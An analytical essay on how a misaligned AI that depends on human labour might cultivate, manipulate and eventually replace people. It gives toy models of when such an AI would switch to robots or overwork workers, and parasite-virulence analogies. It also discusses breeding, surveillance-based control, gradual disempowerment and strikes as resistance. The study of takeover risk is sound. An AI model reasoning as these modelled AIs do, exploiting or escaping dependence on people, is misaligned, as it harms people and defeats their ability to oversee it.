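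RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, hundreds for every listing that YeckehZaare found, though the two counts come from different months. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) reports that some users received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid. One person in Budapest earned $70 for standing for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them, but a human artist had arranged the job. So AI agents can hire people, but they rarely do, and the people advertised have very little bargaining power.

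Some of this work already helps to build replacements. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that the companies buy this footage because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet. RentAHuman also mentions collecting data for AI and robotics companies in its description of itself on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The people who commission this work are trying to sell useful robots, so no AI needs to have planned it.

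### A model of when an AI would switch

Even an AI that intended to replace people would have to decide when. Suppose people do all of its physical work for 60 a year, in any unit of money. Robots could do the same work for 240 a year today, and their cost halves every three years. Switching to robots has a one-time cost of 200. The AI discounts the future at 10% a year, so delaying that payment by a year is worth 20 to it.

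After six years the robots cost 60, the same as people. The AI doesn't switch yet, because it would pay 200 and save nothing. It waits until the robots save it 20 a year, which is what it gains by delaying the payment. That happens when they cost 40:

240 × 2^(−t/3) = 40, so t = 3 × log₂6 ≈ 7.8 years.

Now suppose that the AI also worries about resistance. If each year carries a 1% chance of a strike or shutdown that would cost it 3,000, the expected loss is 30 a year, which raises the effective cost of human labour to 90. The AI then switches after about 5.3 years, when robots cost 70. That is still more than the 60 it pays its workers, so it is paying extra to stop depending on people.

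These numbers are illustrative, though the rate at which robots get cheaper has some support. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The starting cost of 240 is harder to justify. Forethought puts the pay of an American manual worker at about $40,000 a year and the cost of making a humanoid robot at about $100,000. A robot that could do everything a person can, day and night, would be cheap at that price. Today's robots can't do most of the work, so the 240 has to include the cost of the engineering, supervision and breakdowns involved in making machines do it.

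Changing one or two assumptions moves the date a good deal:

| Assumptions | The AI switches after |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 7.8 years |
| Resistance costs 30 a year | 5.3 years |
| Resistance costs 30 a year, and switching costs 600 | 9.0 years |
| Robot costs halve every year | 2.6 years |
| The discount rate is 1% | 6.1 years |
| Human labour costs 50 | 9.0 years |
| Human labour costs 30 | 13.8 years |

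Here, a patient AI replaces people sooner because it gives more weight to the later savings, whereas in Thompson's model patience led the AI to leave people enough to keep them productive.

The expected date of replacement also affects how well the AI looks after people beforehand. Suppose a clinic costs 50 to build and saves 10 a year by keeping workers healthy. If the AI expects to use those workers for 7.8 years, the savings are worth about 54 to it today, and it builds the clinic. If it expects to use them for 5.3 years, the savings are worth about 41, and it doesn't. The clinic also delays replacement slightly by making workers cheaper, but not enough to change either decision. Schools would fare worse, because an AI that planned to replace its workers within ten years would gain nothing from teaching five-year-olds to be engineers. Care might therefore begin to shrink long before machines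 replaced people.

The model leaves out several things that could matter more than anything in it:

- **Progress in robotics.** The AI can't affect the price of robots in the model. A real AI could do robotics research itself, and would have a strong reason to.
- **Growth.** The amount of work stays the same. An AI that wanted ten times as much done could not find ten times as many people, and would turn to robots sooner.
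- **The last few jobs.** The AI replaces everyone at once in the model, but real automation proceeds one task at a time. If a single essential job in chip making resisted automation for twenty years, the people who did it would keep their leverage for twenty years. They might be very few.
- **A limit on how cheap robots get.** If their cost levelled off above 40, the AI with the original figures would never switch.
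- **Falling wages.** People who feared losing their jobs might accept lower pay. That would keep them employed for longer, as the last row of the table shows, but they would be protected by being poor.
- **What people do after losing their jobs.** The model assumes that the risk of resistance disappears with the workers. People can also protest, vote and sabotage after they have been replaced. If the AI expected the switch itself to provoke them, it might wait longer, which is what the higher switching cost in the table represents.

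It also treats people purely as a cost. An AI that valued them for their own sake would not decide in this way.

### Whether people would see it coming

Ending AI's dependence on people would be hard to hide, because it would require mines, chip plants and robot factories that anyone could see being built. Construction would also take time, which people could use to block permits, limit what AI controlled, or insist on keeping certain jobs for humans. This is a stronger version of AI Impacts' point about detection, but the same reply applies, that commercial automation would look no different.

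In AI 2027, the construction happens in the open, and private investors pay for much of it. According to the scenario's short summary, the AI easily gets itself deployed more and more widely because people wanted to do that anyway. Even uneasy governments might be reluctant to slow this down because, as Rodriguez notes, whoever first built a robot economy directed by a superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages. When a robotics company pays people to film themselves washing dishes, observers can't tell from this what a later AI will do with the robots.

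The reply is convincing about intentions, since nobody could tell from a new robot factory whether a misaligned AI stood to gain from it. But people can limit what an AI is able to do without human help even if they don't know its intentions. For example, the American voters who backed limits on data-centre projects in November 2026 did not need proof that any AI was plotting.

A tax on robot labour would be one such limit. With the model's original figures, a tax of 20 a year would delay the switch from 7.8 years to 10.8, and a tax of 40 or more would prevent it. A country that taxed robot labour alone would fall behind its rivals, so it would probably need an international agreement. It would also have to make sure its workers could still do their jobs without an AI's instructions. Otherwise they could strike, but they couldn't keep the power on by themselves. The tax would work only while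 people controlled the government that collected it.

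## The argument that cultivated humans would already have lost control

Even if robots never became good enough to replace people, and an AI looked after its human workers forever, some critics would still call the outcome a catastrophe. An AI that needs people would have to keep some of them alive, but it could decide where they work, what they learn and how many children they have. Like Butler, these critics regard cultivation as a kind of takeover rather than an alternative to one.

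*The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, an American economic research centre, argues that AI is much more likely to domesticate people than to exterminate them. Like AI Impacts, it holds that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself. It adds that millions of people would sabotage an AI that tried, so a clever one would instead look for human champions and reward them. Unlike Brennan-Marquez, the essay treats domestication as a danger.

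### Why kindness might not be enough

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that even the pets of kind owners are not free. Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. Domination therefore requires only the power to interfere, so an owner who lets a dog run wherever it likes still dominates it, because the owner could lock the door tomorrow.

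Governments have power over their citizens too. Sparrow thinks citizens can still be free if they can challenge their government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but he doubts that people could ever do this to a superintelligent AI.

Sparrow does not discuss an AI that depends on human labour. The threat of withholding that labour might give people the check on the AI's power that Sparrow thinks they would lack. The AI's dependence could then protect people's freedom as well as their lives, but only if they were able to refuse to work.

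### Numbers, welfare and control

A cultivated population can do well or badly in three separate respects: how many members it has, how well they live, and how much say they have over their future. Farm animals, for example, are numerous, but many live badly and they have no say over their future.

People slaughtered more than 85.4 billion land animals in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data. That was 1.79% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.88%. About 76 billion of the animals were chickens killed for meat. Chickens would be among the most successful birds in history if success were measured only by numbers.

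These chickens live short and often bad lives. MorningChores, a website about small-scale farming, quotes *Encyclopædia Britannica* as saying that a modern broiler, a chicken bred for meat, reaches 2.3 kilograms in five weeks, compared with four months in the mid-20th century. The website also quotes a report by the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, which says that British farms typically keep 20,000 to 30,000 broilers or more in one building and slaughter them at about six weeks old. Over 100,000 a day die before then. The birds don't choose their food, their mates or when they die, and breeders chose how fast they grow.

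Chickens are a harsh comparison, because farmers want their bodies, whereas an AI would want people's work. A person takes about twenty years to raise and train, so an AI with a long-term need for labour would lose a great deal by wearing its workers out early. It might treat them more like working oxen. Their welfare would then be better than that of chickens, but they would still lack control, since even a healthy ox has no more say over its future than a chicken does.

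| Population | Numbers | Welfare | Control over its future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | Tens of billions raised each year | Mostly poor | None |
| Pet dogs | Hundreds of millions | Often good | Very little |
| Wild wolves | Hundreds of thousands | Mixed | No owner, but people decide how much land they have |
| People in late 2029 in AI 2027 | Billions | Very good | None that the AIs couldn't override |

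Control is harder to measure than numbers or welfare. No individual controls a modern economy, and people already leave many decisions to doctors, engineers and software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore examines whether people can use their institutions to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose both this influence and every realistic means of getting it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Deferring to a chatbot is not in itself disempowering, but it becomes so if it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions.

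By this standard, a city that lets an AI run its power grid still has control if it can replace the AI. If its engineers have forgotten how to run the grid and nobody can teach them, the city has lost control, even if its electricity is more reliable than that of a city that could still replace its AI.

### Shaping people on purpose

An AI that cultivated people might also change them, as farmers change their animals. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a post on an AI risk forum, describes how a superintelligence might breed people for obedience, calmness or skill at particular tasks. It could begin by encouraging couples with its preferred traits to have children, or by offering genetic changes as protection against disease. Later it might control reproduction completely.

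But a human generation takes about 25 years, so an AI that expected to need human labour for only ten or twenty years would gain nothing from breeding people. A commenter on the post pointed out that an AI could also shape people psychologically, through rewards and punishments, which takes far less time. Some chatbots already have personas that influence what their users do.

The Mercatus Center's essay describes a more ordinary version. Companies and governments combine records of what people buy, where they go and what they post, and use them to decide who can fly, hire a robotaxi or open a bank account. Dissidents, aggressive protesters and their families can do less and less, while most people obey the rules and enjoy the services. Governments could build such a system without a misaligned AI, but a misaligned AI running it could decide what counted as good behaviour. It might reward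 people for maintaining data centres and cut off those who organised strikes.

Cultivated humans might not feel coerced. If an AI had taught them from childhood to want what it needed from them, they might report in every survey that they were happy and free. Their high welfare would then be no evidence that they had kept control, and it would make the loss of control harder to notice.

### Losing control without anyone intending it

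People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. It suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could work without people.

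In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. If AI did the work, people would no longer earn that money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace workers with AI even if their managers have doubts, since a firm that insisted on close human oversight could lose out to one that didn't.

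Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. The financial incentive could fade, however. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue by taxing wages, and an epidemic would cut wages by a tenth. The epidemic would cost the government 8% of its revenue, which is a strong reason to pay for hospitals. If taxes on AI companies later supply 95% of revenue and taxes on wages only 5%, the same epidemic would cost it 0.5%. Voters could still demand hospitals, but the government would have much less financial reason to pay for them.

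Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. The effect is not automatic, since Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to staff the police, the army and the civil service. A country where AI also did those jobs would be a harder test of whether democracy can survive.

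In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, until almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. People might end up like cattle in an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence. Governments could prevent the poverty by sharing out the profits of AI, but people would then depend for their income on a state that needed their taxes less and less.

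*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of legal entity for AI agents, answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep voting while elections come to change very little. In this scenario, institutions come to treat human judgement as slow and expensive, so they bypass it. Each time they do, people get less practice at judging, until they no longer have the expertise or standing to dispute the AI's decisions.

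Votes protect people as long as officials, courts and machines carry out what voters decide. A legislature that needs an AI's help to understand its own laws can't easily check whether they do.

Like those who expect a dependent AI to look after people, Kulveit and colleagues think that powerful systems treat people better when the systems need them. Their argument therefore gives little reason to think that people would lose control while AI still needed most of them. But they add that control could fade long before the need for labour ended. An economy that still needed a few million technicians could function without the consent of everyone else.

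### People as part of a larger organism

The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider a closer kind of dependence. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* asks whether people and AI could merge into a single unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. Their main precedent is the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. It arose when two kinds of microbe began living together, in a relationship that was probably loose at first and possibly hostile. The partners later became unable to live alone. One gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy.

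In the future version they imagine, AI would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people would supply energy, reproduction and bodies. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because people made AI, whereas the two microbes had separate origins.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out what such a merger would require. It would not be enough for people and AI to rely on each other heavily. The combination would have to reproduce, and its offspring would have to inherit the features of the combination. Rainey considers three possibilities:

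- AI systems that persist and improve but don't reproduce, as today's mostly do. They can change which people do well, but they don't make people and AI a single individual.
- AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve, and then form lasting partnerships with people. The partners might have conflicting interests, so the partnership would need some way to punish cheating.
- AI that parents pass on to their children. If each child received an AI derived from its parents' AIs, each pairing of person and AI would have its own line of descent.

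This kind of selection might affect companies sooner than families. Rainey points out that companies compete but don't normally reproduce. If an AI stored a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it to a new site and hire people to work with it, which would create something like an offspring company. Competition would favour the combinations of AI and staff that were copied most reliably, and these would probably hire, train and keep people who followed the AI's instructions. Many employers already prefer obedient staff, but a human manager can leave or change their mind, while every copy of the AI would have the same preference.

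Rainey warns that the species that starts such a merger may not end up in charge of it. People could become like mitochondria, which have lost most of their genes and are controlled by the nucleus. The example is useful for the argument about control because mitochondria are subordinate even though they are essential. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), though, Rainey does not predict the merger and only sets out the conditions for it.

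AI might also change people by accident. Brooks (2024), in *Smaller brains?*, compares this with the early history of dogs. When grey wolves began to hang around human camps about 30,000 years ago, people chased away or killed the most nervous and aggressive ones. The calmer wolves survived and had pups, so people began taming wolves before anyone planned to breed dogs.

Brooks suggests that AI might select among people in a similarly unplanned way. If machines store information that people would otherwise have to remember, human brains might become smaller, which would make births safer and do little harm as long as people could still use the machines. If social media reduced people's chances of having children, people who were harder to provoke or distract might become more common. This would make people harder to manipulate, which is the opposite of taming.

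Brooks deliberately leaves out scenarios in which AI enslaves or exterminates people, so this work is not evidence that AI will take control. The Genetic Literacy Project's *AI will influence human evolution. Here's how* reports that Brooks expects AI's genetic effects on people to be small compared with its immediate effects on their lives and culture. The wolf example is relevant mainly because it shows that one species can domesticate another without intending to.

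### Whether needed workers could refuse

If AI can't run without people, those people could stop working or switch it off. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* describe societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. Past reactions to new technology suggest that people would resist. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike, partly to win limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

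Jedlička also admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Most of these protesters had strong grievances, but machines could increasingly do their work, which left them with little leverage. A grid engineer whom an AI can't replace would have great leverage, but might be well paid and have little to complain about. Refusing to work would therefore protect humanity's control only if such engineers were willing to strike for people who had already lost control. Jedlička expects some to take the other side, and imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on AI and who defend it.

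How quickly a strike would hurt an AI depends on the work. If chip makers went on strike, the chips already running would keep working. If those chips last five to seven years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI would lose only about 14% to 20% of its present computing power each year, even if production stopped completely. It would have time to negotiate, hunt for the organisers or train replacements. A strike by power workers could shut down a data centre much faster, once its backup generators ran out of fuel. But the same power stations may serve hospitals and homes, so the strikers could also hurt their neighbours.

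People who depend on AI might be unwilling to switch it off even if they could. The Mercatus Center's essay compares AI to motorways, which governments find hard to remove even where they have damaged cities, because too many people depend on them. A country that relied on AI to distribute food might give in to the AI in a dispute, because switching it off would disrupt the food supply.

Refusal is most likely to work while AI can't easily replace the workers and people can still live without AI. The workers also need to be able to talk to each other without the AI listening. Kulveit and colleagues expect these conditions to become harder to meet. Strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' jobs, machines that replace police officers won't refuse orders, and better surveillance could stop protests before they start. Jedlička's partial answer is that countries have different laws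 and institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds, so if one country lost control, others might still be able to refuse.

People could also win better conditions without regaining any control. An AI facing a strike might offer higher pay and shorter hours, and most strikers would probably accept.

### Whether losing control would be bad

Some people accept that cultivation would mean a loss of control but deny that this would make it a disaster. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg says that a merger of humans and AI would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". Hochberg reasons that the parts lost their autonomy in many of the great transitions in evolution, but the transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life.

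This is reassuring about the whole but not about its parts, because a body is more complex and stable than a loose crowd of cells but also kills its own cells when they are in the way. People would mind being treated like that, even though cells presumably don't. Hochberg's reply works if the merger leaves people able to change its terms, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want to keep human agency as well as cooperation. But people who could still change the terms would not have lost control.

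Others appeal to welfare. *Are we the Wolves now?* suggests that people bred by an AI might suffer much less than people do now, and remarks that dogs are generally happier than wolves in captivity. This comparison favours domestication because captivity is a poor life for a wolf. It would be fairer to compare dogs with wild wolves. Dogs are also a favourable example because people mostly keep them for company and enjoy seeing them happy, which is not why people keep broiler chickens. An AI that kept people for their labour would have no such fondness for them. The post also raises the possibility that an AI might breed people to be unable to question their situation, in which case their contentment would be very weak evidence that they had a good life.

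Luck (2024) gives a more careful defence in *Freedom, AI and God*, arguing that if Sparrow is right, people should also hope that God does not exist. This is because even a perfectly good God would have the power to interfere in human lives, and people could not overthrow or control God. Anyone who would still welcome such a God must think either that Sparrow's argument is flawed or that some domination is worth accepting.

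Luck's comparison is persuasive for a ruler who is certain to be good, but much less so for a misaligned AI that looks after people only while they are useful to it. People who had lost control could not make such an AI keep looking after them once they stopped being useful.

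## What biology shows about how parasites treat their hosts

Parasites depend on their hosts and have mostly not destroyed them, which some people find reassuring when they think about AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers AI systems that escape human supervision and evolve in the wild. Boudry thinks they would be very hard to stamp out but would not end the world, partly because "parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction" and predators rarely kill all their prey. Boudry instead predicts a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

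Boudry mentions one exception, which is that early humans drove several species of large mammals to extinction, but those humans were uniquely intelligent. Escaped AI systems would also have to compete with obedient ones that could help people, and mammoths had no comparable help. Still, the exception may be more relevant than the rule if the worry is about an AI much more intelligent than people.

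The historical record gives the rule limited support. In 2006 the biologists Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty found that infectious disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of the recorded extinctions since 1500. But the record is biased, because a parasite that lives on only one species disappears if it wipes that species out. The parasites alive today are therefore mostly ones whose hosts survived.

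The rule also implies very little about what happens to individuals. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that the number of wild rabbits in Britain fell by an estimated 99% after the rabbit disease myxomatosis arrived in 1953. Rabbits did not die out there. If a disaster killed 99% of people, about 80 million would still be alive, and humanity would not be extinct either.

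### The trade-off model

Biologists once expected parasites to become harmless over time, since a parasite that kills its host destroys what it lives on. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* describes how this view lost support. Experiments could not confirm a universal trend towards mildness, critics disputed the idea from the 1940s onwards, and a few decades later Paul Ewald, Roy Anderson and Robert May described conditions in which harming the host could benefit the parasite. A parasite that makes more copies of itself inside its host usually does more damage, but it may also infect more new hosts.

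Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, review the theory that grew out of this. It starts from R0, the number of new hosts that one infected host infects when nobody else has the disease yet:

R0 = b(a)N/(m + g + a)

Here a is virulence, the rate at which the parasite kills infected hosts, and b(a) is its transmission rate, which depends on virulence. N is the number of hosts it could infect, m is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, and g is the rate at which they recover. The numerator is the rate at which an infected host infects others, and the denominator is the rate at which infections end, so an average infection lasts 1/(m + g + a).

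If transmission did not depend on virulence, the parasite would spread best by doing no harm, as biologists used to think. Suppose instead that the transmission rate b depends on virulence a, with b(a) = c × a^k, where c is a constant and k is between 0 and 1. More harm then brings more transmission, but with diminishing returns. With k = 1/2, for example, a parasite has to be four times as virulent to transmit twice as fast.

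A small increase in virulence raises transmission by a proportion k/a and shortens the infection by a proportion 1/(m + g + a). R0 is highest where the two are equal:

k/a = 1/(m + g + a), so a = k(m + g)/(1 − k).

With k = 1/2, the best virulence is m + g. The table uses invented numbers to compare a short-lived and a long-lived host, with 10% of infected hosts recovering per month (g = 0.1).

| | Long-lived host | Short-lived host |
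|---|---|---|
| Natural death rate (m), per month | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average remaining life without the parasite | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| Best virulence (a), per month | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average length of an infection | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| Infected hosts that the parasite kills | 50% | 50% |

In both columns, a parasite with four times the optimal virulence, or a quarter of it, would have an R0 20% below the maximum.

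The last row is the same in both columns because, at the best virulence, the share of infected hosts that the parasite kills always equals k. The short-lived hosts fare worse because they die sooner, which a count of deaths alone would miss. Cressler and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch, since many experiments measure the share of hosts that die while most models predict the rate at which they die.

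The result is also very sensitive to k. If k is 0.2, the best virulence is a quarter of m + g, and if k is 0.8, it is four times m + g. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains that if transmission rises in direct proportion to virulence (k = 1), there is no best level short of the maximum. The parasite needs its host in all of these cases, but how much transmission it gains by harming the host differs.

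The model also assumes that evolution maximises R0. Lion and Metz (2018), in *Beyond R0 maximisation*, challenge treating this as the normal case and departures from it as exceptions. One well-known departure occurs early in an epidemic. Cressler and colleagues report that theorists generally agree that more virulent strains do best while uninfected hosts are plentiful, because spreading quickly then matters more than keeping each host alive.

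### Hosts with little time left

According to the formula, a parasite should exploit a host harder if the host will soon die anyway. Sparing such a host gains the parasite little, because something else will probably end the infection soon.

Theory predicts that parasites will evolve to kill faster when their hosts die early from other causes. Cressler and colleagues call this one of the theory's most widely accepted predictions, but they found surprisingly few tests of it. In several experiments, parasites whose hosts died early did evolve to kill faster than parasites whose hosts died late. But when Ebert and Mangin replaced 80% of the hosts, the parasite became milder. Later theorists explained that the high turnover had left fewer strains competing inside the same host, and such competition favours virulence. The prediction can also fail if the parasite makes its host more vulnerable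 to other dangers, such as predators.

For an AI that relied on human workers, the arrival of capable robots would have the same effect as a high natural death rate. Suppose that people can work for 40 years on average (so m is 0.025 a year), that nobody escapes the arrangement, and that k is 1/2. The AI's best rate for wearing people out is then also 0.025 a year. If the AI expects robots to replace everyone after about five years on average, m rises by 0.2 a year and the best rate rises to 0.225, nine times as high. Overwork alone would then wear out the average worker in about four and a half years instead of 40.

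An AI's gains from people may not follow this curve. If they did, an AI could respond faster than a parasite. Parasites adapt to short-lived hosts over many generations, whereas an AI that could forecast progress in robotics could start working people harder years before the robots arrived. Such an AI would stop paying for clinics and also wear its workers out.

Recovery has the same effect as natural death in the formula, which has an awkward implication for people who hope to free themselves. If they were going to switch the AI off soon whatever it did, it would have less reason to preserve them. A threat that depended on how the AI behaved would work differently. *Death is overrated*, a paper on virulence, considers whether detection limits how much harm a parasite does, as well as the host's death. Suppose that each unit of virulence also leads to d units of removal, because somebody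 notices the harm and acts. The best virulence becomes

a = k(m + g)/((1 − k)(1 + d)).

If d is 3, it falls to a quarter of its previous level. So people would be safer if they could reliably notice and respond to mistreatment than if they set a date for shutting the AI down.

### How the parasite reaches its next host

How a parasite spreads affects how much it loses when its host dies. One that spreads through contact between hosts usually needs its current host to stay well enough to meet others.

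A parasite that passes only from host parent to offspring needs its host to reproduce. Killing or sterilising the host ends the parasite's line too, so this route should favour mildness. Cressler and colleagues found strong support for this in experiments and comparisons between species. Among the worms that live on fig wasps, for example, the species that spread more often between unrelated wasps do more damage. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports the same effect in a plant host.

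Few parasites spread only from parent to offspring, however, because they risk dying out if some offspring escape infection. Most also infect unrelated hosts. In theory, parasites that use both routes should still evolve lower virulence as the disease becomes common, because few unrelated hosts remain uninfected and most new infections come from parents.

A parasite that can survive outside its host loses less when the host dies, an idea biologists call the Curse of the Pharaoh. The first mathematical models supported it only when the number of infections was still changing, but later models supported it more widely, for instance when parasites are released only after the host's death. Among 16 parasites of the human respiratory tract, those that survived longer outside the body, such as smallpox, killed a larger share of patients. A comparison of 16 viruses that infect bacteria found the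 reverse. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common relationship between how much they harm their hosts and how well they spread.

Some parasites need their host to die. Many parasitic worms mature only inside a predator that eats their current host, and *Ophiocordyceps* grows its stalk from a dead ant. Even these parasites may do better by delaying the host's death, because a host that lives longer can feed more of their growth. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* points out that if transmission rises faster and faster with virulence, the parasite does best at the highest possible virulence.

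Parasites that can't travel far should also evolve to be milder, because a virulent one soon surrounds itself with hosts that are already infected or dead. Cressler and colleagues report considerable experimental support for this prediction. One experiment used an insect virus that spreads mainly when insects eat infected corpses. Restricting the insects' movement made the virus less infectious.

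*Persona Parasitology*, a forum post, applies these routes to chatbot personas that get users to spread text that recreates them. It predicts that a persona that depends on a long private relationship with one user will do less damage than one that spreads by getting users to post online. A persona that reaches future models through their training data could do even more harm, since the user only has to upload the text once. If AI systems passed the persona directly to each other, nothing would select against harming people, though the persona would not necessarily be harmful.

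### What happened to the rabbits

The best-known test of these ideas began in 1950, when Australian scientists released myxoma virus, which causes myxomatosis, to control European rabbits. It killed tens of millions, possibly hundreds of millions, within a few months. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) gives the original strain's death rate as 99.8%.

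Mosquitoes and fleas carry myxoma virus from the infected skin of one rabbit to the next. The original strain killed rabbits within about 10 to 12 days, leaving insects little time to pick it up. Strains that killed more slowly therefore spread better and became dominant within two years, although they still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Most strains that researchers collected between 1951 and 1980 killed 60–95% of laboratory rabbits, with an average survival time of 17 to 28 days.

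This is the textbook example of a parasite becoming milder, but even the milder strains killed most of the rabbits they infected. An experiment with fleas, which Kerr and colleagues describe in their 2015 review, helps explain why. The rabbits that passed on the virus best stayed ill for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that recovered were poor sources of infection, whichever strain they had caught, so their survival did not help the virus spread.

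Rabbits also recovered partly because they evolved resistance. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combined the results of 37 trials in which researchers had infected wild Australian rabbits. Resistance rose quickly in the first ten years, levelled off for another 10 to 15, and then rose sharply again after European rabbit fleas became established as new carriers. In Britain, where rabbits already had these fleas, resistance developed more slowly. But by 1976 nearly 80% of the rabbits from one British site survived a strain that would have killed most of their ancestors.

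The virus seems to have evolved in response. In the 2022 study, Kerr and colleagues infected laboratory rabbits with no special resistance with five strains from 2012. Within 9 to 13 days, three of the strains had killed every rabbit they infected or made it so ill that the researchers put it down. The rabbits' immune systems collapsed and bacteria often spread through their organs, which had not been typical of the original disease. Wild rabbits suffer less from such strains because they are more resistant. Still, the virus did not become steadily less harmful, and better defences in the host may have favoured a more dangerous parasite.

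In its original host, a South American forest rabbit, the same virus usually causes only a harmless skin tumour. The tumour lasts for weeks, and mosquitoes can pick up the virus from it. The virus depends on rabbits as much in Australia as in South America.

### Experiments with viruses of bacteria

Each continent provides only one history of myxomatosis, and the virus, the rabbits and the insects all changed at once. Phages, viruses that infect bacteria, allow cleaner tests because researchers can control how they spread.

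In an early experiment of this kind, Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991) used a phage that slows its host's growth without killing it. The phage can either infect new bacteria or pass to its host's daughter cells when the host divides. Zimmer (2005), in *From Enemies to Friends*, reports that when Bull's team created conditions that favoured inheritance, the phages became much milder within a few dozen generations. Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, alternated the two routes by forcing the phages to infect new hosts at set intervals and preventing new infections the rest of the time. Cressler and colleagues count both among the experiments in which more inheritance reduced virulence and more infection of new hosts increased it.

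A later experiment complicates the rule. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, grew a related phage with bacteria and transferred the cultures to fresh liquid 20 times. The share of uninfected bacteria they added at each transfer ranged from none to 100% across treatments, with 18 populations per treatment. To their surprise, the phage helped the bacteria grow from the start.

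When phages could both infect new hosts and pass to daughter cells, the infected bacteria evolved to grow fastest of all, although the simple rule predicts that adding new hosts would weaken the partnership. These phages helped the bacteria they had evolved with, but they no longer helped the original bacteria and even slowed their growth. Relying on inheritance alone was risky for the phages. When Shapiro and colleagues added no new hosts, they could not recover any phage from 15 of the 18 populations.

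Cooperation can also create dependence. Zimmer describes how Joel Sachs and Bull gave two competing phages genes for resistance to different antibiotics, then added both drugs, so that only bacteria carrying both phages survived. By about round 20, one phage had lost the ability to make its own shell, and after 50 rounds the two often travelled in a single shell. The antibiotics had made each phage need the other from the start, but the permanent dependence evolved only after the phages had begun to cooperate.

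### How well the evidence supports the model

A few successes can make a theory look better than it is. Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues therefore searched 6,122 studies of animal diseases for data that could test the model's main assumptions, and found only 29 studies they could use (*Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, 2019).

They put the data on a common scale, on which a slope of 1 means that a typical-sized increase in one quantity goes with a typical-sized increase in the other. These are the results from the broader of their two sets of studies:

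| Relationship | Studies | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Faster copying inside the host and more virulence | 14 | 0.64 |
| Faster copying inside the host and more transmission | 10 | 0.94 |
| More virulence and more transmission | 9 | −0.02 |

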